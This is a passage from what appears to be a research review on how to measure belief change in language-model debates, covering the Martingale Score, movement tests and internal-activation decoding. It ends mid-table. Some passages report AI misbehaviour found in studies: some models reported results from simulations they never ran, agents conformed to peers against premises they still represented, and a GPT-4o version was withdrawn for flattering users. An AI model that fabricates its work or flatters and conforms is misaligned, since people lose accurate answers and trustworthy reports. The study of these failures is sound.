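Two people repeated GPT-4o's task, one on 20 problems and the other on 18, and their credences correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. This is good evidence that GPT-4o reads the transcripts much as people do. It doesn't show that GPT-4o or the people recovered the reasoning model's credences, because all of them were giving their own. The check also compares levels of credence, while the Martingale Score depends on changes in credence. Two raters could agree that one claim is likely and another unlikely, which is enough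 for a high correlation, and still disagree about which paragraph raised or lowered the credence.

### Entrenchment and error

If the Martingale Score measures bad reasoning, models with scores further from zero should be less accurate where there is an answer to check. He et al. tested this in forecasting by comparing setups, each a combination of model, prompt and way of reasoning. Setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. Answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. For solitary reasoning, the fitted line is only slightly better than that when the Martingale Score is zero, which indicates no entrenchment, and worse when it is 0.04.

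He and colleagues did not find this relationship in paper review. They suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as an answer key. That is plausible, but the score might also track accuracy on factual forecasts and not on matters of judgement. That would be a serious limitation, because people most need a measure that works without answers for matters of judgement.

He and colleagues also write that entrenchment "harms accuracy" and that they have demonstrated causality in forecasting. Their evidence is a correlation across setups, with statistical controls for the model, the prompt and the way of reasoning. A model that understands a question poorly might both stick to its first impression and forecast badly, without either causing the other. The experimenters did vary the prompts, but a prompt that forbids any mention of the opposing view can damage reasoning in several ways,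 so it can't isolate the effect of entrenchment. The correlation also ignores the sign of the score, so a strongly negative score counts the same as a strongly positive one, although it means the opposite of entrenchment. Twelve of the 18 debate scores in forecasting were negative.

Their data also show that credences had a small tendency to move closer to the truth, so entrenchment doesn't rule out progress. An agent can learn from its reasoning and still put too much weight on what it thought before.

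### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

The Martingale Score, as applied here, gives every step the same role in one regression. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test that follows a credence along its whole path. It is based on the idea that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become more certain. Uncertainty is measured as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at complete certainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence over all the steps. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

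The proof takes a few lines. If a credence goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The factor 2p − 1 is fixed before the evidence arrives. A Bayesian's expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of each later step, so the total also averages zero.

With the 80% signal, the credence moves from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The squared movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. But this match is guaranteed, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5. The two amounts would be equal wherever the agent moved next, even if it jumped to 0.99 for no reason.

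A second signal allows a proper check. Suppose the first signal moved the agent's probability to 0.8, and a second, independent signal arrives that is also right 80% of the time.

| Second signal | Probability | New credence | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 0.68 | 0.941 | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Disagrees | 0.32 | 0.500 | 0.090 | −0.090 |
| Average | | 0.800 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

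When the signals disagree, the agent ends up less certain than before. The two averages are still equal.

If movement is larger than the fall in uncertainty, the agent is changing its mind too much for what it learns. Overreacting to new signals or neglecting prior knowledge has this effect. If movement is smaller, the agent is becoming certain after changing its beliefs too little. For example, the agent with a Martingale Score of 0.35 had an average squared movement of only 0.006, while its uncertainty fell by 0.041.

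Over a single step, the two tests measure nearly the same thing with opposite signs. When priors average 0.5, or changes average zero, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals −2 times the Martingale Score times the variance of the priors. Here that is −2 × 0.35 × 0.05 = −0.035, which matches 0.006 − 0.041. The movement test is more useful when someone has recorded a credence after every turn of a long debate.

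The test needs a lot of data. In their 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin describe a woman whose credence in an election result goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her movement comes to 0.21, and she ends slightly less certain than she began. One such path is only weak evidence against rational updating. For a credence that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, the expected movement is 0.25, but their bound rejects rational updating at the 5% level only if movement exceeds 2.69. To combine many paths in an ordinary statistical test, they recommend total movement of at least 3. A change of 0.1 in credence adds 0.01 to movement, so an experimenter would need about 300 such changes.

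A much larger dataset came from a forecasting project in which 3,408 people gave 593,218 credences about 291 world events. Movement in these credences was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half as well, so the excess was partly a stable trait. Since even volunteers who updated their forecasts for months departed from Bayesian updating, it is unreasonable to assume that a language model's departures from it are peculiar to machines.

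### Agents that pass without learning

Neither test uses the evidence, so an agent can pass without responding to any. An agent can also fail even though its reasoning was fine. The following table shows the expected results for six agents over many questions, with priors that average 0.5.

| Agent | Martingale Score | Movement minus fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its credence | Zero | Zero |
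| Moves once, up or down by the same amount at random | Zero | Zero |
| Picks a new credence at random each round, centred on its starting point | Zero from first to last, negative from step to step | Positive |
| Raises every credence by 0.1 | Zero | Zero |
| Starts underconfident and corrects itself | Positive | Negative |
| Updates rationally, but someone measured its prior with error | Negative | Positive |

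He et al. suggest training models to reduce their Martingale Scores and checking whether their accuracy improves. This would test causation much better than the current correlation does, but a model could learn to get the best score by ignoring everything it reads.

Random movement fails the movement test only if it reverses itself. Suppose an agent starts at 0.7 and each round picks 0.9 or 0.5 by coin toss. In the first round, average squared movement and the average fall in uncertainty are both 0.04. In the second, average squared movement is 0.08, but average uncertainty doesn't fall. Total movement is 0.12, three times the total fall in uncertainty. Comparing only the first and last credences would give a slope of zero, because the average final credence is still 0.7. The slope for the second round would show that high credences tended to fall and low ones to rise.

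The agent from the opening section that trusts a guessing speaker behaves similarly. It passes the test after one message. If it is then at 0.8, a second message is equally likely to move it to 0.941 or 0.5, because the speaker is guessing. Its average credence drops to 0.72, so it has moved too much. A long enough exchange can therefore expose misplaced trust even when nobody knows the answer.

A constant drift is harder to detect. An agent that becomes 0.1 more confident in every claim clearly violates the martingale rule, but the Martingale Score misses this because it measures only the slope of the fitted line, and a constant drift changes only the intercept, β₀. The obvious remedy is to test whether the average change is zero. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, 100 paths began from a prior of 0.6 that should have been 0.5. The test of average change detected the problem 52% of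 the time, while the movement test detected it 6% of the time.

A slope on the agent's own prior may also fail to detect a bias toward agreeing with the user. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. He et al. had already tested it. The withdrawn version scored 0.070 for solitary reasoning on ChangeMyView, compared with 0.067 for the version in the main experiment. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but no one could have identified the problem from these figures.

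The underconfident agent presents the opposite problem. Suppose it gives 0.7 to claims of a kind that are true 80% of the time, and 0.3 to claims that are true 20% of the time. If it then thinks harder and moves to 0.8 and 0.2, its expected Brier score improves from 0.17 to 0.16. Yet its Martingale Score is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, worse than the entrenched agent's 0.35. The fault is in the starting credences, but the slope doesn't distinguish this from faulty updating. This could easily happen with language models, because they often give their first credence before doing any work on the problem. In forecasting, larger scores correlate with worse accuracy, which is some evidence against underconfident starting credences as the explanation, but opinion questions allow no such check.

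Errors in measuring the prior push the slope down, because any error added to the prior is subtracted from the measured change. With true priors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and independent errors of 0.1 in either direction, an agent that never changed its belief would appear to have a slope of −0.17, and the entrenched agent's slope would shrink from 0.35 to about 0.13. The positive scores for solitary reasoning may therefore understate entrenchment. The negative scores for debate might come entirely from GPT-4o's inconsistency as a rater, which could be measured by having it rate the same transcripts twice.

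### When a martingale is good news

He et al. treat martingale beliefs as the mark of a rational agent. Choi et al. prove that belief in the correct answer is a martingale in their model of debate, and conclude that debate doesn't help. These views are compatible because they concern different averages.

Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.8 to each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true. It then receives a separate signal about each claim that is right 80% of the time. If the agent updates correctly, its average credence in the claims stays at 0.8, because the rises and falls cancel out. He and colleagues examine this average, which anyone can calculate without knowing which claims are true. The agent's credence in the right answer, however, starts at 0.8 for the true claims and 0.2 for the false ones, an average of 0.68. After the signals, this second average rises to 0.765. Choi and colleagues'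 theorem is about the second average, which requires an answer key. If it doesn't change, the agent has learned nothing that helps it find the truth.

If an agent is Bayesian and well calibrated, its expected credence in the right answer is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). When its uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by 0.042, this credence rises by twice as much, about 0.085. Its expected Brier score is also p(1 − p), so it improves by 0.042. The expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected movement, so movement brings the agent closer to the truth on average.

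In the urn model, by contrast, movement makes beliefs less accurate. In the earlier example with three agents, one round of debate left the average belief in the right answer at 0.6, with an average squared movement of 0.011. If we treat these beliefs as credences, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.160 to 0.171. But the expected change in belief is zero on every question, so these agents would pass both the Martingale Score and the movement test, however many rounds they debated. Their credences would spread out as though they were learning, and we would need an answer key to find that their more confident answers were not right more often.

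This also explains why both Zhu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe breaking the martingale as an achievement. Zhu and colleagues turn it into a *submartingale*, a sequence whose expected next value is at least as high as its present one. The sequence is the agents' credence in the correct answer, which should rise when they learn. But an agent whose credence in "yes" rose predictably, whether or not "yes" was correct, would be biased.

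### Checking the size of an update

A better test would measure whether a credence moved by the right amount for the evidence. Filbry and colleagues do this without an answer key. In their version of Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no questions such as "Does it swim?" They also ask the model how probable each reply would be for each candidate animal. They apply Bayes' rule to these figures and compare the result with the credences the model gives after seeing the replies. A model that is wrong about which animals swim can still do well, because the test measures only whether its conclusions follow from its own assumptions.

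They measured the mismatch by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In the direction they used, it is large when the model nearly rules out a candidate that is still possible according to the calculation. Without written reasoning, all five models diverged substantially after a few questions. The three models that could use reasoning did much better with it on, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

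Filbry and colleagues also built tasks with a known correct posterior. A model had to identify an invented protein from experimental results, given all the relevant probabilities. Models with reasoning got almost exactly the right credences in the simple version, and their few errors were arithmetic slips. In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so it has to be estimated by simulation. Models that couldn't run code identified the need for a simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to the correct answer. Current models can therefore update properly when given the probabilities, but these results don't show that they do so in an argument.

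*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced a Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which measures how closely a model's changes in credence agree with Bayes' theorem. Across five families of models that had only been pretrained on text, larger and more capable models updated more coherently.

Credences can also drift without any evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to write down a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question, and read the model's probability for each option directly from its output. The model received nothing new between answers except its own previous ones, so its expected probabilities should have stayed the same. Instead they shifted over roughly the first five answers before levelling off. Showing the model five of its own independent answers at the start removed most of the drift.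 Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. Debate experiments often last only two or three rounds, so a model that sees its previous answers may still be drifting at that stage for reasons unrelated to its opponents.

Applying the Twenty Questions method to debate would mean asking an agent how likely it was to hear a particular argument if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. This is easy enough when the only possible replies are yes and no, but there is no fixed list of arguments a debater might make, and a debater who is trying to win chooses the most convincing one available. How much the argument should move a listener depends on how good an argument the debater could have found for the other side.

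## Has an agent changed its position or only its statement?

People who go along with a group don't always come to believe what it says. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others, secretly working for him, had given the same wrong answer. Many people repeated the wrong answer at least once. Herbert Kelman later distinguished public *compliance*, in which a person only says what the group says, from private *acceptance*, in which the person comes to believe it. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) applies this distinction to debates between AI agents, where a count of changed answers includes both agents that were persuaded and agents that only went along.

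A psychologist can ask people again in private to see whether they have changed their minds, but a language model cannot be questioned this way because it responds to any new question together with the text of the debate. It is also unclear what private acceptance would be in a model, or whether models have beliefs at all.

### What would count as a belief

Murray Shanahan argues that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth in many matters because that helped them leave descendants. A model might likewise keep track of which claims are true because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein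 leave open whether any model does.

The standard methods for finding out what people believe don't work well on models. An economist can encourage people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to their Brier scores. A model can't receive the money, and there is little reason to think it would want it. But researchers can inspect and alter every step of a model's computation, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They would call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

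- *Accuracy*: it is usually right about things the model can be expected to know.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic and probability, so it doesn't mark a claim and its negation as both true.
- *Uniformity*: it works the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

This standard is demanding, and a change of answer in a debate doesn't show that any of the four conditions holds. Researchers who study debate usually settle for an easier but less direct measure of the agent's position.

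### Asking, sampling, reading probabilities and decoding

| Method | What it gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | One stated answer or rating | The answer may depend on the audience |
| Sample many answers | How often the agent gives each answer | The estimates are noisy, and every sample is still a statement |
| Read the probabilities of answer options | How likely the model is to choose each option next | An answer already in the prompt can dominate |
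| Decode internal activations | Concepts the model is processing but has not stated | A model can represent something without believing it |

Asking an agent what it believes is the easiest method, but its answer can depend on who is listening. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which side of a question to defend, and they were much more likely to switch sides when told that the judge held the opposite view. The models had been told to persuade the judge, so they may have switched for tactical reasons, and the switches are weak evidence of what they would otherwise conclude. An agent's stated reasons also help little, because many changes of answer in debate are determined before the agent writes any reasoning.

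*From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong et al., 2025) tracked positions through debates about Fibonacci Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from a pile, and each may take up to twice as many as the opponent just took. The best move can be calculated. The researchers asked for a move 20 times and treated the share of responses that named a given move as the model's belief in it. After three rounds of debate, the share had risen for every move that started above 50%, whether the move was good or bad.

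Small samples don't explain this result. With 20 responses, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so some moves will have had shares above 50% by chance. Those shares should tend to fall when measured again, but they rose.

To explain the pattern, Oh and colleagues model a debate between two agents. If both choose the same move, they keep it. If they disagree, a move wins with a probability equal to its original share, p₀. A move's share p then changes each round according to

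new p = p² + 2p(1 − p) × p₀.

A move whose share starts at 0.6 rises to 0.648, 0.694 and 0.736 over three rounds, and one whose share starts at 0.4 falls to 0.352, 0.306 and 0.264. Unlike belief in Choi and colleagues' urn model, these shares are not a martingale, and they would produce a positive Martingale Score.

Oh and colleagues conclude that an argument's popularity, not its logic, determines whether it wins. But the first step of their formula, from 0.6 to 0.648, matches the earlier example of three agents that adopt the majority answer, so majority voting alone could produce the same rise. The formula has an average error of −2.5% on the data, but positive and negative errors can cancel out in such an average. A direct test would vary the quality of the arguments while keeping their popularity fixed.

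Sampling also can't show whether an agent accepts a position or is only complying. If an agent has read the debate and then names the popular move in 18 of 20 responses, it may be convinced, or it may be consistently going along with the group.

An agent's probabilities can reveal a change in position even when its top answer stays the same, as when a peer's message raises another option from 1% to 40%. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) propose a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far a text shifts a model's probabilities toward a chosen set of probabilities. One of their examples is the instruction to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog. A model that complies would count as persuaded, because they define persuasion as a text's ability to alter the answer. That definition is reasonable for their purpose, but it doesn't distinguish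 pretending from believing.

An agent's actions offer another check on what it says. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions. Before and after each debate, they asked the models for their views and gave them tasks in which the choice of a software tool implied a view, much as choosing a vegan restaurant implies some support for veganism. GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and its action in 40.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated view less often (24.9%) than its action (40.0%).

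We therefore can't assume that models are always quicker to change what they say than what they do. These are also overall rates, so we can't tell how often a model changed both its statement and its action on the same question. In a related experiment, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. Stated views changed early, but actions kept changing in later rounds, so a short debate may not reveal the full effect of persuasion on behaviour.

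### Agreement that leaves the answer where it was

Qian analyzed the same debates in five ways. Agents answered 50 survey questions about political and social issues, then replied to one another in groups of two or three. Each group consisted of copies of one model, different models from one company, or models from different companies. For each reply, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile one to test the other's position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other agents saw only the reply.

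Tone had a very large effect on reported agreement, the first reading. Depending on the group, agents strongly agreed with 70.7% to 96.3% of messages under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Agents hardly ever reported strong disagreement, even under hostile instructions, and did so in 9 of 7,797 replies across all tones. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly moved to "leaning agree", while agents from different companies were more likely to lean toward disagreement.

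For the second reading, a judge model rated the text of the replies without seeing the agents' own ratings or the tone instructions. Its ratings matched the agents' 81.8% to 92.2% of the time, so hostile instructions made the replies themselves more critical, not just the agents' ratings of them.

The third measure was whether an agent's answer changed from one turn to the next, which happened only about 4% to 5% of the time. When agents strongly agreed with an objection to their own view, they switched answers every time in groups from one company and 55% of the time in mixed groups, though each figure comes from 20 cases or fewer. They switched at most 3.1% of the time when they kept disagreeing with the objection. Conceding an objection is therefore a better sign of a changed answer than agreement in general. However, the agent writes its agreement rating and its answer together, so it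 may just be keeping them consistent.

The fourth reading used output probabilities, which were available for two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. After an agent's first turn, the option it had chosen usually kept a probability above 90%. When another agent disagreed, that probability rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

These steady probabilities may reflect the prompt more than how firmly the agents held their positions. When Qwen's prompt contained only the question, its chosen option had a probability of 45.9%. When the prompt also contained the early discussion, including Qwen's own answer, the probability was 93.0%. Qian attributes the jump to the agent having already stated an answer, which fits what Kumaran and colleagues found. Qian also turned off written reasoning for these readings, which may partly explain the low probability with the question alone.

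Qian used a *filler control* to isolate the effect of an argument. An agent rated its own earlier statement of its position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree) under two versions of a prompt. The latest message was another agent's real argument in one version and a neutral sentence about procedure, repeated to about the same length, in the other. Everything else was identical, so the extra text alone could not explain a difference between the ratings.

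When both agents were leaning toward disagreement, Qwen's average agreement with its earlier statement was 6.74 (completely agree) after filler and 5.81 (mostly agree) after the real argument. Inkling's rating barely changed. The filler control shows that what the other agent wrote had some effect on Qwen. But filler doesn't contradict anyone, so Qwen may have responded to being contradicted rather than to the quality of the argument.

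For the fifth reading, Qian compared each agent's opening answer with its last one. They were the same in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. Forcing agents to disagree had little effect on their answers. When Qian privately told one agent to oppose the other, the share of recipients whose replies leaned toward disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share who changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

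Qian cautions that all of these are responses to a particular context, not measurements of lasting beliefs. The questions have no correct answers, so we can't say whether the agents were right to keep their positions. They may have had little reason to change them because, as Qian points out, agents with the same prompt and similar knowledge will seldom mention something the others haven't considered. Hao and colleagues' agents adopted a peer's answer far more often, but on factual questions where the agents had disagreed from the start.

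### A premise that nobody mentions

To look for signs of compliance inside the model, Ni and Zou first tried to decode the answer that an agent privately preferred on multiple-choice questions. They tested the decoder by having a coordinator tell the agent which letter to report, whatever its own answer was. In 1,000 cases where the agent's own answer was known to differ from the one it reported, the decoder never ranked the agent's own letter first, so it can't be trusted to detect compliance in a debate.

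Ni and Zou then looked for a premise instead of an answer, using facts that take two steps to work out. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", for example, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The agent first answered correctly on its own. Then three scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Neither the agent nor its peers mentioned Spain or Italy. Just before the agent answered again, Ni and Zou checked whether "Spain" could still be decoded from its activations.

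Ni and Zou's decoder, a *Jacobian lens*, turns the activations in an intermediate layer into a ranking of words by estimating how changes in that layer affect the final layer. They counted how often the original entity, here Spain, ranked in the top 100 of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 entries, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of zero means that the two entities appeared in the top 100 equally often.

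| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Score for original entity | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Score for original entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The scores are for agents that gave in to their peers. With their earlier answers visible, agents from three of the four models still represented the original entity while stating the peers' answer. The simpler *logit lens*, which applies the model's own output step directly to an intermediate layer, scored at most 0.06 in these agents. The result can therefore depend on the decoder. It also depends on the cut-off, since the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models when Ni and Zou counted only the top 10 words.

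An agent that can see its earlier answer, Madrid, might be inferring Spain from it. To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with the words "answer submitted", and the original entity was still present in all four models. It was also present in agents that had not answered before hearing their peers, so the model can work out the entity from the question alone. "Silent dissent" is therefore a slightly misleading name, because the agent need not be keeping an old opinion while it says something else.

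Hiding the earlier answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, but lowered Llama's. How much agents appear to agree can therefore depend heavily on whether the debate program shows them their previous answers.

Ni and Zou also tested whether the represented premise could still influence the answer. In agents that had given in, they pushed the activations toward the original entity. This made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, while pushing toward an unrelated entity did so in only 8% and 9%. The same intervention had almost no effect on Gemma and none on Llama, although pushing directly toward the original answer worked in every model. These tests were exploratory, and Ni and Zou chose the most effective strength of push after seeing the results. The results are some evidence that the Qwen models meet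 the condition of use, but they don't show whether the premise was influencing the answer, without amplification, when the agent gave in.

Even better evidence of this kind would not show that an agent believes a premise it represents. A question about the Sagrada Familia may activate a representation of Spain in a model that no longer relies on that premise. The answer also depends on what the agent thinks the capital of Spain is. An agent that had come to think it was Rome would still represent Spain and would sincerely answer Rome. A useful further check would be to leave the peers' answers in view and ask what language people speak in the city around the church. An answer of "Spanish" would be stronger evidence that the agent had kept the premise.

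Failing to find the premise is even weaker evidence. In one control, a coordinator ordered agents to name the wrong country or other entity regardless of what they believed, and they nearly always obeyed. Although these agents were complying by design, the scores for the original entity were only 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and between 0.00 and 0.04 for the other models. An agent that is told what to say may not work out its own answer. Llama's score of 0.03 is therefore no evidence that its agents were sincerely persuaded.

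Scripted peers may also make silent dissent look more common than it is. When copies of each model debated freely, 29 Llama agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one on facts they knew, but only 2 to 6 agents did so for each of the other models. In those 29 Llama agents, the original entity scored 0.20, so the effect isn't confined to scripted debates. But in the first round after the opening answers, a vote based on the candidate answer that ranked highest in each agent's activations was slightly less accurate than a vote on the agents' stated answers in all four models.

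In later rounds, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated votes fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while the accuracy of its decoded votes stayed between 66% and 69%. The agents appear to have held more accurate positions than they stated, but conformity doesn't explain the gap. Of 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given, and only 2 adopted a peer's answer. Ni and Zou could not find the cause.

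### Keeping a written record of beliefs

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of reading a model's position by storing one outside the model. Each agent has a record of arguments for and against a claim. When a message arrives, a model extracts its arguments, and a classifier or a model scores each one's strength, *s*, from 0 to 1. If two arguments on the same side are nearly the same, only the stronger counts, so an opponent can't gain by repeating itself. A program then calculates the agent's position from the odds in favour of the claim. Each supporting argument multiplies the odds by 1 + *sw*, and each opposing argument divides them by 1 + *sw*. The weight *w* is called *anchoring* for the agent's initial arguments and *uptake* for those it meets later.

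Suppose an agent starts with two supporting arguments of strength 0.8 and an anchoring of 0.5. Its odds are 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. The program converts odds to a position between −1 and 1 using (odds − 1)/(odds + 1), which gives 0.32, or mild support. The agent then meets an opposing argument of strength 0.9. If its uptake is 1, its odds fall to 1.96/1.9 = 1.03 and its position to 0.02, or almost neutral. If its uptake is 0.2, its odds fall only to 1.66 and its position to 0.25.

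The program passes this position to a language model, which writes the agent's next reply. Another model's ratings of the replies had a correlation of 0.96 with the assigned positions. Readers can look up which argument changed an agent's position and how much weight it had, which they can't do with a transcript of an ordinary debate.

The record doesn't show whether the agent was right to move. The classifier learned its scores from people's ratings of argument quality, and a convincing argument can have a false conclusion. The researcher also chooses the weights. In one comparison, two agents with opposing views ended up closer together when Yang and colleagues' rule set their positions than when a model revised its own position after each message. Higher uptake would produce more convergence whether or not the arguments justified it. When Yang and colleagues applied the rule to real discussions,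 it predicted the final opinions of 2,495 people only slightly better than assuming that nobody had changed their mind.

The record also doesn't show what the underlying model would have concluded by itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They impose the rule on the model that writes the replies and treat the model's own updating as a separate question.

In a simpler kind of record, the model does the updating. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025) wrote beliefs into an agent's prompt, each with a strength from 1 to 5, along with an instruction about how open-minded to be. They give an equation in which an argument shifts a belief by the argument's force multiplied by the agent's open-mindedness. In the experiments, however, they asked the model to estimate the new strength after reading the debate. The updated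 number is therefore another self-report, although its regular format is convenient.

Agents with belief boxes changed their beliefs more often when told to be open-minded. The number of opponents had less consistent effects. On general-knowledge questions, a Llama-3.3 agent that started with the right answer abandoned it in 18.4% of debates against one opponent and 15.0% against three. On ethical cases, Phi-4 changed more often against four opponents (47.0%) than against one (35.2%), while GPT-4o-mini almost never changed.

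A record can also create an incentive to look more certain. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, store each agent's view as a network of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support, and the program logs every revision. The strength of the overall thesis is, by default,

average strength of the claims × n/(n + 1),

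where *n* is the number of claims. A thesis with one certain claim scores 0.5, while one with four claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.56. Agents try to maximise this number, and the program advises them on whether to strengthen their claims or add new ones. Giovannelli and Kent expect cross-examination to punish inflated strengths. That may happen, but a rising score would still show only that the agent had built a position that did well under these rules, and it could do that for a false thesis.

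### When the conversation ends

If someone really changes their mind, we expect the change to outlast the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, in people, 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect was still there a month later. But a language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so a change produced by a sound proof is lost as completely as one produced by a peer's bluff. If an agent returns to its old position in a fresh conversation, that is therefore not evidence that it was merely complying.

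A more informative test would give the agent only the argument that seemed to persuade it, in a fresh conversation that leaves out who made the argument, how many others agreed, and what the agent had answered before. If the agent reached the new answer again, the argument would be enough to produce it. If it did so only when shown the whole debate, something else in the debate must have contributed.

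Published tests of this kind are hard to find. Geng and colleagues compare answers given before a conversation with answers given while it is still in the prompt, and Qian and Ni and Zou also take their measurements during the discussion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) comes closest, reporting that models gave way more readily when a user rebutted their answer in conversation than when they assessed the dispute as a neutral judge. Casual rebuttals that expressed certainty succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for fully reasoned ones. Some apparent persuasion therefore depends on being contradicted in conversation, and would probably disappear in the test just described.

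Changes can last if developers train a model on its own disagreements, as Liu and colleagues did. But such training changes the model's skill and doesn't show whether any one argument had convinced it.

Many assistants now also keep notes from one conversation to the next, so a change can survive as text, but only the parts the system writes down. If agent A from the opening example saves only "91 is not prime", it will probably give the right answer next time, but by relying on its own earlier statement. If it saves "7 × 13 = 91", it can check the reason again.

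## Do the quality of a discussion and the agreement it reaches show progress?

The evidence so far has come from the participants' answers, probabilities and internal states, but the conversation itself can also be assessed. Political scientists have long done this with parliaments and citizens' panels, because the questions they discuss seldom have a known correct answer. They look at whether people gave reasons, responded to one another and reached a considered view. AI agents can do all of this fluently, so their debates may score well even if no agent learned anything.

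### Scoring what people say

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues introduced the *Discourse Quality Index* in 2003 to score each contribution to a discussion for justification, respect and appeal to the common good. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to debates between AI agents and added measures of *reciprocity* and *argument repertoire*. Reciprocity is whether a speaker responds to someone else's point, and argument repertoire is the number of different reasons a speaker gives for each side.

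| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0 to 3) | Gives no reason | Gives several reasons or a sophisticated one |
| Common good (0 to 2) | Appeals to personal or group interest | Explicitly appeals to the good of society |
| Respect (0 to 2) | Dismisses others | Explicitly respects others or their counterarguments |
| Reciprocity (0 or 1) | Ignores others | Takes up a specific earlier point |
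| Argument repertoire | No reasons | No upper limit |

None of these scores depends on whether a reason is sound. In a debate about whether to finish two nuclear reactors, someone might say that the country should because it has already spent 1.6 trillion won on them. This is a complete reason, so it would probably score 2 for justification. But the money is gone whatever the country decides, so having spent it is a poor reason to continue.

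Researchers have also not established thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, as *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* by Bächtiger and Lindell points out. The paper uses a best-practice case as a benchmark instead.

### Comparing reasons with preferences

The *Deliberative Reason Index* measures what people think rather than how they talk. It compares how much people agree about which considerations matter with how much they agree about what to do. Two people who see an issue the same way should favor similar actions, and people who see it differently should usually favor different ones.

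Suppose three people are discussing transport in their town. Each ranks four considerations and four plans:

| | Considerations, most important first | Plans before, best first | Plans after, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clean air, access, trade, cost | Tram, bus lanes, car park, no change | Tram, bus lanes, car park, no change |
| Ben | Clean air, access, cost, trade | Car park, no change, bus lanes, tram | Tram, bus lanes, no change, car park |
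| Cal | Cost, trade, access, clean air | Tram, bus lanes, no change, car park | No change, car park, bus lanes, tram |

Before the discussion, Ben cares most about clean air but wants a car park, and Cal cares most about cost but wants a tram. A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). In this simplified version of the index, the score improves as the gap between the two correlations shrinks.

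| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on plans, before | Gap, before | Agreement on plans, after | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
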